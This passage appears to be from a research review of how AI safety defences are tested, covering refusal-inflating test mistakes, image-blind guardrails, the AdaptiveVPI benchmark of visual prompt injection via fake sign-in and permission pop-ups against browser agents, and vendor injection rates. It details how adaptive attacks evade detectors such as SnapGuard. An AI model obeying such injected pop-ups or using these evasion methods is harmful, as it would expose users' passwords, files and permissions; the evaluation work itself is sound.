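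This was the largest of seven such comparisons. In six of them, using the plain request inflated the benefit by 18 to 60 points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, where ECSO's benefit was 27 points with the disguised request and 24 with the plain one. ECSO may still be useful against the attacks it was built for, where the harmful content is in the picture. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that ECSO held two image attacks to a success rate of about 10% on an older model but was ineffective against attacks that relied mainly on text.

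When the researchers tested each step separately, inserting the plain request in step 4 alone lowered the success of the programming disguise from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. In that step the model was answering the plain request, which it was more likely to refuse, so the drop did not come from ECSO recognising the attack better. Inserting the plain request in step 2 alone, where the model checks its answer for harm, changed attack success by at most 4 points, although the researchers had expected it to matter most there. For the formal-logic disguise, no single step had a significant effect.

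How much a defence gains from reading the plain request depends on how it uses the text. On the two open models, WildGuard appeared to lower attack success by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request, but by only 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker sent. A third defence, SemanticSmooth, rewords the prompt several ways and chooses among the answers by majority vote. It cut the success of the programming disguise on InternVL3 from 57% to 2% or 3%, whichever text its internal judge read, because the protection came from the rewording.

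### The cause in released test code

A careful tester could make this mistake by following the published software. ECSO's reference code fills every step from a single field for the user's prompt. That works for an undisguised request, which has only one text. A disguised attack has two, the plain request and its disguised version, and the code has no separate field for each. If the field contains the benchmark's plain request, the program runs normally and reports a low attack success rate.

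Zhang and colleagues then read the code of four other test systems and of a widely used benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. The benchmark stores the plain request and the text sent to the model side by side, without marking which is which. One defence's code also stores both but never uses the plain request. Another defence processes only the model's answer, so this mistake cannot occur there. A third system keeps the two texts in separate, documented fields, as the researchers recommend.

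They found no other published result that this problem had inflated. The only confirmed case is their own set of ECSO tests, so the audit shows how easily the mistake could happen but not that it is common. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a toolbox with 13 attacks and 15 defences, already defines a defence's input as what the attacker sent. But studies do not normally report which text each step read, so readers cannot check for the mistake.

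Tests can also give away useful information in other ways. *VLSBench* (2024) describes picture-safety tests whose written questions repeat the harmful content of the picture, so a model can refuse without using the picture. A guardrail may also have been trained on the test questions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrail models and found that performance fell by as much as 57.2% on new prompts, which suggests that some had been trained on the public benchmarks. Stronger attacks, like those used to retest the twelve chatbot defences, would not necessarily reveal these problems.

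### Filters that never receive the picture

To test whether three guardrails covered images as well as text, Zhang and colleagues sent them plain requests as text, then as pictures of the same words with a placeholder sentence. They used harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones chosen because they are easily mistaken for harmful. The table shows how many of each 100 requests the guardrails blocked.

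| Guardrail | Sent as | Harmful | Harmless, easily mistaken | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

WildGuard and Llama Guard accept only text, and the test software removed the picture before calling them. Each filter therefore gave the same verdict on all 300 pictures, whatever they contained, and the zeros follow from this set-up. A reader needs the harmless columns to see this, because the block rate for harmful requests alone suggests that both filters are very bad at recognising harmful pictures.

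More training or a stricter threshold may help a filter that judges pictures badly, but neither can help one that never receives them. In that case, the developer has to add a filter that reads pictures, or software that extracts their text for the existing filter. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both pictures and text, closed the gap, but it also blocked 11 to 14% of ordinary harmless requests, far too many for a consumer chatbot.

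The documentation for commercial filters describes similar gaps. OpenAI's moderation filter accepts text and images but not audio. Several of its harm categories, including instructions for illegal acts, cover only text, and an image sent without text scores 0 in them. A developer could easily misread that 0 as meaning the image is harmless. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* page recommends the 8B version for text and offers a separate model for images. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* page, its guardrail service runs the 8B version and does not examine images linked in a model's response. Amazon's image filter does not support images with embedded video, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*.

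A guardrail that does receive a channel can still misjudge it. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing content with blank images, blank video, silent audio or meaningless repeated words. A good guardrail should pass these, but existing ones often flagged them as unsafe. The study also paired harmless pictures, recordings and videos with wording typical of jailbreaks, and the guardrails often flagged these because of the wording.

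### Refusals and harm prevented

A guardrail can produce every refusal and still prevent little harm. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain text requests on both open models, so it accounted for every refusal on each. It lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 0% on Pixtral, but only from 5% to 0% on InternVL3, because InternVL3 had refused 96 of the 100 requests without the guardrail.

Detecting this difference requires a matched run with the same model and attacks but no guardrail, because the share alone does not show it. For the programming disguise on InternVL3, the attack success rate was 57% in the matched run and 48% with WildGuard. WildGuard blocked 28 requests, but only nine fewer attacks succeeded, so many of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. The nine-point reduction was not statistically significant. Repeating both runs gave 61% without WildGuard and 45% with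 it.

Newer models differ in the same way. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested one guardrail with three models that operate software for a user. The guardrail lowered the attack success rate from 76.7% to 37.2% on Qwen3.7-Plus, from 40.1% to 14.5% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 33.7% to 23.8% on Claude Opus 4.8. In percentage points, the drop on Qwen was about four times the drop on Opus, so a developer who quoted only the Qwen result would overstate the guardrail's benefit to Opus users.

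A matched comparison can still overstate a guardrail's benefit if the tester looks only at tasks the assistant failed without it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that, with a guardrail, an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without one. If the assistant's behaviour varies between runs, it might have passed some of those tasks on a second try without the guardrail. Running the 151 tasks again without it would show how many.

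When two guardrails are tested on different models, a difference in results could come from either the guardrail or the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared two guardrail systems by paying people to attack them. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system, which protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one, which protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in models matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the guardrail. That may be right, but this comparison cannot confirm it. The counts are also so small that, if the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer one about a quarter of the time.

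### Limits of the refusal study

The results for the three settings come from only two open models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and two kinds of disguise. The hosted models in the ECSO tests were mostly small or old, and the vendor withdrew one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, before the researchers could run the corrected test on it. Other models may refuse many more or many fewer of the requests that a guardrail passes, which would change the guardrail's share.

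With 100 prompts per test, an attack success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Results also varied by up to 10 points when the researchers repeated tests on different days. When they repeated the whole comparison on the open models, WildGuard's inflation stayed within 6 points of the first result each time, but one of ECSO's four figures fell from 23 points to 10. The ranking of the defences by inflation is therefore more reliable than any single number for ECSO.

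Exact matching identifies the guardrail's blocks with certainty, but automated judges counted the model's refusals and the successful attacks. Four judges who scored the same ECSO responses agreed that attack success fell, but the rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks. Their method of separating the guardrail's blocks from the model's refusals works only when the guardrail replaces the model's answer with its own message. A defence that rewrites the prompt leaves no blocks to count, so only a matched run can measure its effect.

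### Baselines for a layered defence

A study of a guardrail needs at least these runs, all on the same model:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model alone, under attack | The harm the model would do without the guardrail |
| Model with guardrail, under the same attacks | The harm that remains, with guardrail blocks and model refusals counted separately |
| Both versions, on harmless requests | The refusals that the guardrail adds for ordinary users |
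| All of the above in every input channel | Whether the guardrail receives text, pictures, sound and video, and how well it judges each |

Researchers tend to neglect testing the model alone on harmless requests, but they need this baseline to measure how many refusals a guardrail adds, just as they need one to measure how many attacks it stops. With no defence installed, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20% of harmless requests sent as text and 79% when Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture. Adding ECSO raised the second figure to 81%. A tester who hadn't run the model alone might attribute all 81% to ECSO, which added about two points.

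*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran a later version on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Some of the flagged conversations may have been harmful, so this is not quite a false alarm rate. As *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out, a block rate cannot measure false alarms until someone has established which blocked items were harmless. But nearly all traffic to a consumer chatbot is harmless, so the false alarm rate is unlikely to be much above 0.05%.

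The test inputs should also include any other text the product passes to the guardrail. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia articles made guardrails more likely to judge a request safe. This reduced false alarms but also caused the guardrails to miss harmful requests. A guardrail tested only on bare requests could therefore appear stricter and better at catching attacks than it would be in the product.

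## Browser assistants: ten and eleven defences on mock websites

A browser assistant that looks only at a screenshot cannot tell where a button leads, because the address is in the page's code. A pop-up asking the user to sign in again may therefore look the same whether it opens the real sign-in page or a criminal's copy. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark built around such pop-ups. They are a form of visual prompt injection, in which an attacker puts misleading content on the screen for the assistant to see. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded in about 92% of runs on average, but most of the defences had already failed against the unadapted versions.

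### Ordinary pop-ups with hidden destinations

Earlier tests mostly used pop-ups that stated the attacker's demand openly. In *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), for example, a pop-up might tell the assistant to find a file of bank details and use it to fill in a form. The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI look like ordinary website notices. Two are checks that the visitor is human, two are sign-in prompts, and two are requests for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension.

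Each pop-up's button leads to one of three harmful outcomes: an immediate file download, a sign-in form that the attacker controls, or a permission page with a single "Allow" button. The researchers combined the six pop-ups and three outcomes with mock versions of ten websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC, to make 180 pages. Each site has one harmless user task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television on Walmart. The files, passwords and attacker addresses were harmless stand-ins.

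The study tests two kinds of agent, or assistants that can act as well as answer. The browser-use agent receives a screenshot and a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields. The computer-use agent receives only the screenshot and chooses where on the screen to click. Both run on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran each page three times, giving 540 runs per defence for each agent.

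### Ten trials per page

The fixed attack uses the same six pop-ups against every defence. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, the wording of any prompt or examples it uses, and how it decides, but does not have its weights or gradients. After each trial, the attacker also receives the defence's explanation or measurements. This feedback is realistic for defences that have been published, because an attacker can run a copy. A company's private filter would probably show an outsider only that it had blocked something.

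A language model, again Qwen3-VL-8B, uses this feedback to rewrite the pop-up. It can write a title of up to eight words, text of up to 40 words and a button label of up to three words. It can also dim the page behind the pop-up and give the attacker's page either a plain background or a picture of the real site. It cannot change the user's task, the pop-up's theme, the button's destination or the form on the attacker's page.

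The attacker has at most ten trials per page, including one with the original pop-up, and stops at the first success. If none succeeds, the researchers keep the version that got furthest. They then run the successful or furthest version three more times and score only those runs. The 92% is therefore the average success rate of a finished page on a single visit. By contrast, the search attack in the retest of twelve chatbot defences needed only one success in up to 800 queries.

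### Three stages of one attack

Zhang and colleagues measure how far each attack gets:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it then tries to do something there, such as clicking or typing.
- Compromise means that it requests the file, types any text on the sign-in page, or sends the permission request.

An alarm ends the run, and the agent's next action does not take place. If *α* is the step of the first alarm, *u<sub>s</sub>* the page at step *s* and *a<sub>s</sub>* the action the agent proposes there, the first two measures are

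$$\text{diversion}=\mathbf{1}[\text{for some } s\le\alpha,\ u_s \text{ is the attacker's page}]$$

$$\text{engagement}=\mathbf{1}[\text{for some } s<\alpha,\ u_s \text{ is the attacker's page and } a_s \text{ is an interaction}]$$

An alarm on arrival at the attacker's page therefore prevents engagement but not diversion.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A user asks the browser-use agent to find a well-reviewed babysitter on Care.com, and a pop-up asks for permission to send notifications. By the third step, the agent has clicked the button and reached the attacker's permission page, which counts as diversion. The SnapGuard defence then raises an alarm because the page looks too plain, and the run ends without engagement or compromise. For the next trial, the attack puts a picture of the Care.com site behind the permission box. This time SnapGuard raises no alarm, the agent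 clicks "Allow", and the attacker's server receives the permission request, so the run counts under all three measures.

Measuring these stages separately helps show whether an attack failed because of the defence or because the agent was incompetent. In *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar gap when they ran the older VPI-Bench pop-ups on their undefended browser-use agent. It tried to follow the instructions in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful task in 35.1%. It completed 59 of the 63 runs where the task was only to upload a file, but just 1 of the 108 where it also had to delete or edit one.

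The AdaptiveVPI tasks are easier to complete. Without a defence, the browser-use agent reached the attacker's page in every run that had one, and completed the harmful action in 83.9% of those runs. The diversion and engagement rates exclude direct downloads, which have no attacker's page to visit, but the compromise rate includes them. That is why the browser-use agent's overall compromise rate (89.3%) is higher than its engagement rate (84.7%).

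### Results for the defences

Six of the eleven defences are detectors, which inspect the page. WARD, a model trained to recognise injections, comes in two sizes. SnapGuard measures how visually complex a screenshot is and searches its text for phrases that tell an agent to act. The other three come from *WAInjectBench* (2025), an earlier comparison of detectors. Embedding-I and Embedding-T are simple classifiers for images and text, and the LLaVA prompt uses an older model to check screenshots for attacks. Embedding-T needs the page's text, so the computer-use agent can't use it and has only ten defences.

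DeAction checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task. The other four defences change only the agent's prompt. Three add warnings taken from earlier attack studies. The fourth, ICD, from *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (2025), adds worked examples in which an agent considers the risks before planning an action.

The table shows compromise rates, so lower is better. The means are calculated from the rows for the individual defences.

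| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adaptive | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not reported | 92.0% | not reported |
| WARD, smaller | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD, larger | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Embedding-I | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| LLaVA prompt | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
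| Embedding-T | 89.3% | 94.3% | – | – |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| VPI-Bench warning | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Pop-ups warning | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| WASP warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| ICD | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| **Mean of the defences** | **81.4%** | **92.0%** | **78.2%** | **91.9%** |

### What the 92% averages contain

Adaptation raised the mean attack success rate by about 11 points on the browser-use agent, and SnapGuard alone accounts for more than half of that rise. On the computer-use agent, the mean rose by about 14 points, and SnapGuard, ICD and DeAction together account for about five-sixths of the rise. Most of the other defences could not get much worse, because the fixed pages already compromised the agent about as often as they did with no defence.

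Several of those failures were predictable. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024) had found that telling an agent to ignore pop-ups, one of the eleven defences, gave almost no protection. In the paper that introduced SnapGuard, the LLaVA model and Embedding-T detected no attacks in any of eight categories. Including such weak defences helps check earlier results, but it also raises the average. Adding three more useless prompts would push the mean even closer to the undefended rate without providing any more information about SnapGuard or DeAction.

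The adaptive results also lack a baseline, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how the adaptive attack performs against an undefended agent. The three detectors from *WAInjectBench* give a rough idea, since they never raised an alarm on the fixed pages and their results there exactly matched those with no defence. With these detectors in place, the adaptive attack raised the browser-use agent's compromise rate to between 94.3% and 95.9%. If the detectors still raised no alarms, the search had made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent rather than better at evading a defence.

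With DeAction, 74.1% of attacks on the browser-use agent succeeded, which is roughly 21 points below a baseline of about 95% but only 15 points below the fixed baseline of 89.3%. With ICD, 69.8% of attacks on the computer-use agent succeeded, about 26 points below the rate for the detectors that never raised an alarm. Both defences still let most attacks through, but they stopped more than the headline average suggests.

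Their remaining protection varied by type of page. Under the adaptive attack, DeAction limited compromise of the browser-use agent to 43.3% on permission pages, because it often classified granting permissions as unrelated to the user's task. ICD limited compromise of the computer-use agent to 46.7% on sign-in pages, probably because its examples show an agent refusing to enter a password. A different mix of outcomes would have changed both defences' overall scores.

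### How SnapGuard passed the fixed test

SnapGuard had by far the best results on the fixed pages, but almost all its alarms came from its image-complexity check. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, designed this check on the theory that injected content makes a screenshot unusually smooth. For each pixel, it measures how sharply the brightness changes there, which is also called a gradient but is unrelated to the gradients attackers follow. It then calculates how much those values vary across the image:

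$$\phi(x)=\text{mean of }g^2-(\text{mean of }g)^2$$

Here *g* is the strength of the brightness change at a pixel. SnapGuard raises an alarm if *φ* is below 4,450, a threshold chosen so that at most 5% of harmless images fall below it. Two harmless screenshots in the paper scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

A harmless border can trigger the check. Suppose a fifth of a screenshot's pixels lie on edges with a strength of 200 and the rest have a strength of 0. Then *φ* is 200² × 0.2 × 0.8, or 6,400, and the page passes. If a blank border doubles the image's area, only a tenth of the pixels lie on edges. *φ* falls to 200² × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3,600, and SnapGuard raises an alarm although the page's content is the same.

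Something similar happened in the benchmark. The browser-use agent's screenshots had uniform borders, which pushed most of the fixed pages below the threshold before the agent had clicked anything. With the computer-use agent, SnapGuard usually triggered later. The agent reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of the runs that had one but never interacted with it, because the researchers had made those pages very plain. All the compromises were direct downloads, where no such page appears. About 131 of the 180 download runs (73%) were compromised.

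The fixed test therefore gave SnapGuard a cue that a real attacker has no reason to provide. A phishing page that copies a bank's logo and layout would probably contain enough detail to pass without any search. When the adaptive attack could restore the background picture, the compromise rate rose to 80.6% on one agent and 78.3% on the other.

The original tests had not revealed this weakness. Du and colleagues found that removing the complexity check lowered the detection rate from 66% to 49% across their eight attacks, so the check looked useful. SnapGuard also still did well when they added random noise to the images, but they did not test an attacker who deliberately tried to get past a threshold.

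### WARD's near-perfect scores elsewhere

WARD failed for a different reason. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *WARD* that it caught every attack in four outside benchmarks and raised false alarms on only about 0.25% of steps during ordinary browsing. They also trained and tested it against an adaptive attacker, which got past the final version in at most 5.62% of cases, with ten attempts per case. Yet the fixed pages in AdaptiveVPI compromised agents protected by WARD in 87.0% to 92.0% of runs.

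WARD can still detect the attacks it was built for. When Zhang and colleagues tested it against the explicit VPI-Bench pop-ups, it reduced compromise to zero on both agents. WARD's own adaptive attacker could reword an injection, but a separate model discarded any attempt that was not a valid malicious instruction. A normal-looking sign-in notice with a hidden destination may never have passed that filter. An adaptive test can therefore explore one type of attack thoroughly but provide little evidence about another.

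Against the same explicit pop-ups, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced the browser-use agent's compromise rate to zero, from 35.1% with no defence. A developer with only those results could not have distinguished between the three defences. On the fixed AdaptiveVPI pages, their compromise rates on the same agent range from 15.9% to 88.7%.

### False alarms on harmless pages

Zhang and colleagues also ran each agent on harmless versions of the ten sites, three times with a clean page and three times with a cookie banner. DeAction raised alarms in 5 of the 60 runs on the computer-use agent and 43 of the 60 (72%) on the browser-use agent. Few people would keep an assistant that was disrupted that often. On the browser-use agent, DeAction prevented only about a fifth of the compromises under the fixed attack. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a harmless run may last longer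 than an attack and give DeAction more chances to raise an alarm.

None of the detectors raised a false alarm in its 60 runs. Three of them never detected an attack either, so their result doesn't show that they can tell harmless pages from attacks. The test left out the pages most likely to trigger false alarms from SnapGuard, such as a real sign-in page with a plain background. Du and colleagues had measured a false alarm rate of 14% on a larger set of harmless screenshots. The AdaptiveVPI test also used only 20 different pages per agent, so a defence that wrongly blocked one page in twenty could easily have passed.

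### Retraining on the attacks

Zhang and colleagues then trained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages. To test for false alarms, they replaced the instructions in the benchmark's pop-ups with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations.

| Measure | Agent | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise by the fixed attack | Browser-use | 87.0% | 0% |
| Compromise by the fixed attack | Computer-use | 91.5% | 0% |
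| False alarms, harmless versions of the pop-ups | Browser-use | 1.1% | 76.7% |
| False alarms, harmless versions of the pop-ups | Computer-use | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms, harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | Browser-use | 0% | 42.1% |
| False alarms, harmless VPI-Bench pop-ups | Computer-use | 0% | 45.6% |

The false alarms suggest that the detector had largely learnt to recognise pop-ups, whether malicious or not. The attacks were designed to look like legitimate notices, so there may have been little else to learn from a screenshot. Without the false alarms, the first two rows would make it look as though retraining had solved the problem.

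The 0% is also weak evidence of protection against new attacks. The original detector's rates in this comparison match its rates on the full set of fixed pages, so the test apparently included pages used in training. Every site used the same six texts, which would have made them easy to memorise. Zhang and colleagues do not report an adaptive attack on the retrained detector. A better test would exclude some sites and pop-up themes from training, then let the attacker adapt to the retrained detector.

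In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such overlap can matter for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal signals. On one model, the chance that a classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector could score well by learning the style of each dataset.

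False alarms can arise in the same way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests text detectors on prompts in unfamiliar formats, for example wrapped in code or padded with other text. Most of the errors were false alarms, because the detectors had learnt to associate the format with attacks. Retraining WARD on harmless pop-ups as well as malicious ones might reduce its false alarms, but it would probably need the button's destination to tell a harmless notice from a malicious one that looks the same.

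### Replaying recorded runs

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested most of the defences on recordings of undefended agents. They gave the recordings to each detector and to DeAction, and cut each recording at the first alarm. This saves computing time and tests each of these defences on exactly the same behaviour. Only the four defences that change the prompt required new runs, so small differences between them and the undefended agent could be due to chance.

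Replaying recorded runs is a reasonable way to test a detector that can only stop the agent. As *SafeMCP* (2026) explains, stopping a recorded run has the same effect as stopping a live one, because everything before the alarm is unchanged. The same paper tests defences live if they affect what the agent does next. Even for a stop-only detector, replay is valid only if the agent doesn't know about the detector. In *agent-risk* (2026), agents told about a safety check abandoned their tasks more often than expected from recordings of uninformed agents.

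DeAction does not fit the replay method, because it is meant to correct the agent rather than end the run. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), DeAction explains its objection and lets the agent propose another action, up to three times. In the paper's live tests, 78% of the actions it flagged eventually led to an acceptable one, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with DeAction as without it. A false alarm might therefore delay the user by a few seconds instead of ending the task, so the 43 interrupted runs probably overstate the harm. Letting the agent try again could improve or weaken security, because the agent might then ignore the pop-up or propose a harmful action that DeAction accepts.

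AdaptiveVPI also tested a weaker version of DeAction than the original. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-VL-8B, while Ning and colleagues used GPT-5.1 Instant in their live tests and found that a weaker model noticeably reduced DeAction's accuracy. The GPT-5.1 Instant version cut attack success from 60% to 6% on an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But those attacks were not adapted to DeAction, so the two studies differ in both defence and attack strength. Neither shows how well the stronger version would work against an adaptive attacker.

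### Simplified pages and small models

On the mock sites, clicking the pop-up's button may be the only way for an agent to make anything happen, because the background is just a picture of the home page and the pop-up has only one button. An agent on the real Walmart site could close the pop-up, use the search box or follow a link to televisions. The lack of alternatives probably raises the compromise rates for undefended agents. It also prevents the study from measuring whether a protected agent still completes its user's task.

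"Compromise" also covers more than the word suggests. Typing any text into the attacker's sign-in form counts, even if the agent invents a username, and so does requesting a file that never finishes downloading. The rates therefore measure how often an agent takes a dangerous step rather than how often a user loses a password. The researchers can check each event in the logs, which avoids the judging errors that affect many chatbot studies.

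An 8-billion-parameter model served as the agent, DeAction's guard and the attacker. A stronger agent might be misled by the pop-ups less often, and a stronger attacker might do better within its ten trials. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve. This caveat matters most for DeAction on the browser-use agent, where adaptation added only 3.7 points. The small rise could mean DeAction is hard to evade or the attacking model was not good at evading it.

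To see whether the results depended on the agent's model, the researchers took pages that had compromised the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs and tried them on two other models without further changes.

| Model | Browser-use agent, mean compromise | Computer-use agent, mean compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, on the same pages | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 84.1% | 92.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 94.7% | 83.9% |

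These rates are far higher than the 7% at which Bayoumi and colleagues' successful jailbreaks transferred from one defended model to another. One reason is that an ordinary-looking notice can work without exploiting a quirk of a particular model. Another is that pages that had failed against Qwen were left out, which for some defences removed about a quarter of the 180 pages.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the same pages on the new agents without a defence, because the high rates alone could not show that the pages had evaded the defences. The agents might have clicked the buttons anyway. Pages adapted to SnapGuard compromised the Gemma browser-use agent in 91.3% of runs both with and without SnapGuard, so the evasion carried over. This is expected, because SnapGuard checks only the screenshot, and changing the agent's model does not change the page. ICD, which relies on the agent to apply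 its examples, kept more of its effect, lowering the compromise rate on the Muse computer-use agent from 97.7% to 82.7%.

The transfer tests vary the agent's model but keep the same defences and simplified pages. The largest model has 30 billion parameters, and the study does not test any released browser product, which may combine a stronger model with several safeguards.

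## Company tests of browser assistants and attacks on released products

Most published figures on how well finished browser assistants resist attack come from the companies that sell them, and Anthropic publishes the most. It reports attack success rates in its system cards, the test reports that accompany each new model. The press reported three of these rates in 2026: 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Claude Opus 5. The rates come from two interfaces, two kinds of attack and different sets of safeguards, so they don't form a single trend.

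### Where the three figures come from

VentureBeat took the 17.8% figure from the system card that Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It is the success rate of a single injection attempt while the model operates a computer's graphical interface, not a browser result. The attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. With 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 78.6% of scenarios. After Anthropic added safeguards that scan incoming content for injections and warn the model, the single-attempt rate fell to 9.7% and the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

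An earlier version of Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason before acting, so Anthropic and Gray Swan replaced it with a stronger version. The earlier version also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking after 200 attempts. Anthropic could therefore have published a rate of either 0% or 78.6% for Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts, depending on which version of Shade it chose to report.

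The 31.5% does come from a browser test, with ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. It is the share of all attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards. At least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the environments, or 63%. A later VentureBeat article cites a rate of 0.5% with safeguards from the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports the same 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards but only 0.08% with them, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The safeguards may have improved between the two tests, though the difference is only about five successes.

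The zero for Opus 5 comes from the same browser test with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, switched on. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect what the assistant reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and an attack has to get past both. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* mentions that the zero depends on auto mode, but its headline credits the model.

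### Why 200 attempts did not break every scenario

If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.822<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. Shade would then have broken every scenario, but it failed in more than a fifth of them.

Anthropic's later cards report 14 computer-use scenarios, and every 200-attempt rate in the Opus 4.6 table is a multiple of one-fourteenth, so the 78.6% is almost certainly 11 of 14. If the other three scenarios were practically immune, attempts in those 11 succeeded about 23% of the time on average (17.8% × 14/11). With safeguards, the same calculation gives eight vulnerable scenarios with an average success rate of about 17%. The safeguards seem to have protected three more scenarios but left the remaining eight fairly easy to attack.

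The average of 17.8% may thus not match the risk of any task a user would give the assistant, since some were much riskier and others much safer. But Shade's attempts are not independent, because it learns from earlier ones. It may have kept trying similar attacks in the three scenarios where none succeeded, and a different attacker might have succeeded there.

### Browser results by model version

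The table gives Anthropic's browser results for models with thinking enabled. "Scenarios" counts the environments where at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

| Test set | Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| 129 environments | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
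| 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| 129 environments | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| 110 environments | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 110 environments | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| 110 environments | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| 110 environments | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% | 0 |

The second set comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 appear in both sets and have lower rates in the second, although Anthropic reports no change to either model. Rates are therefore comparable only within a set. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, yet their unprotected rates are 6.04% and 29.7%. The different environments probably explain part of that gap, and Fable's extra classifiers may explain some of the rest.

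An older figure is even harder to compare with the rest of the series. When Anthropic released its Chrome extension more widely with Opus 4.5, it reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. The 8.0% is a quarter of Opus 4.8's unprotected rate, but it came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and made 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic did not report the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. At 1.4% per attempt, that share could be as high as about 76% if all environments were equally vulnerable, or far lower if they were not.

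In the first set, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 did better still. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was true on the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card, but not on the unprotected browser test in the same card.

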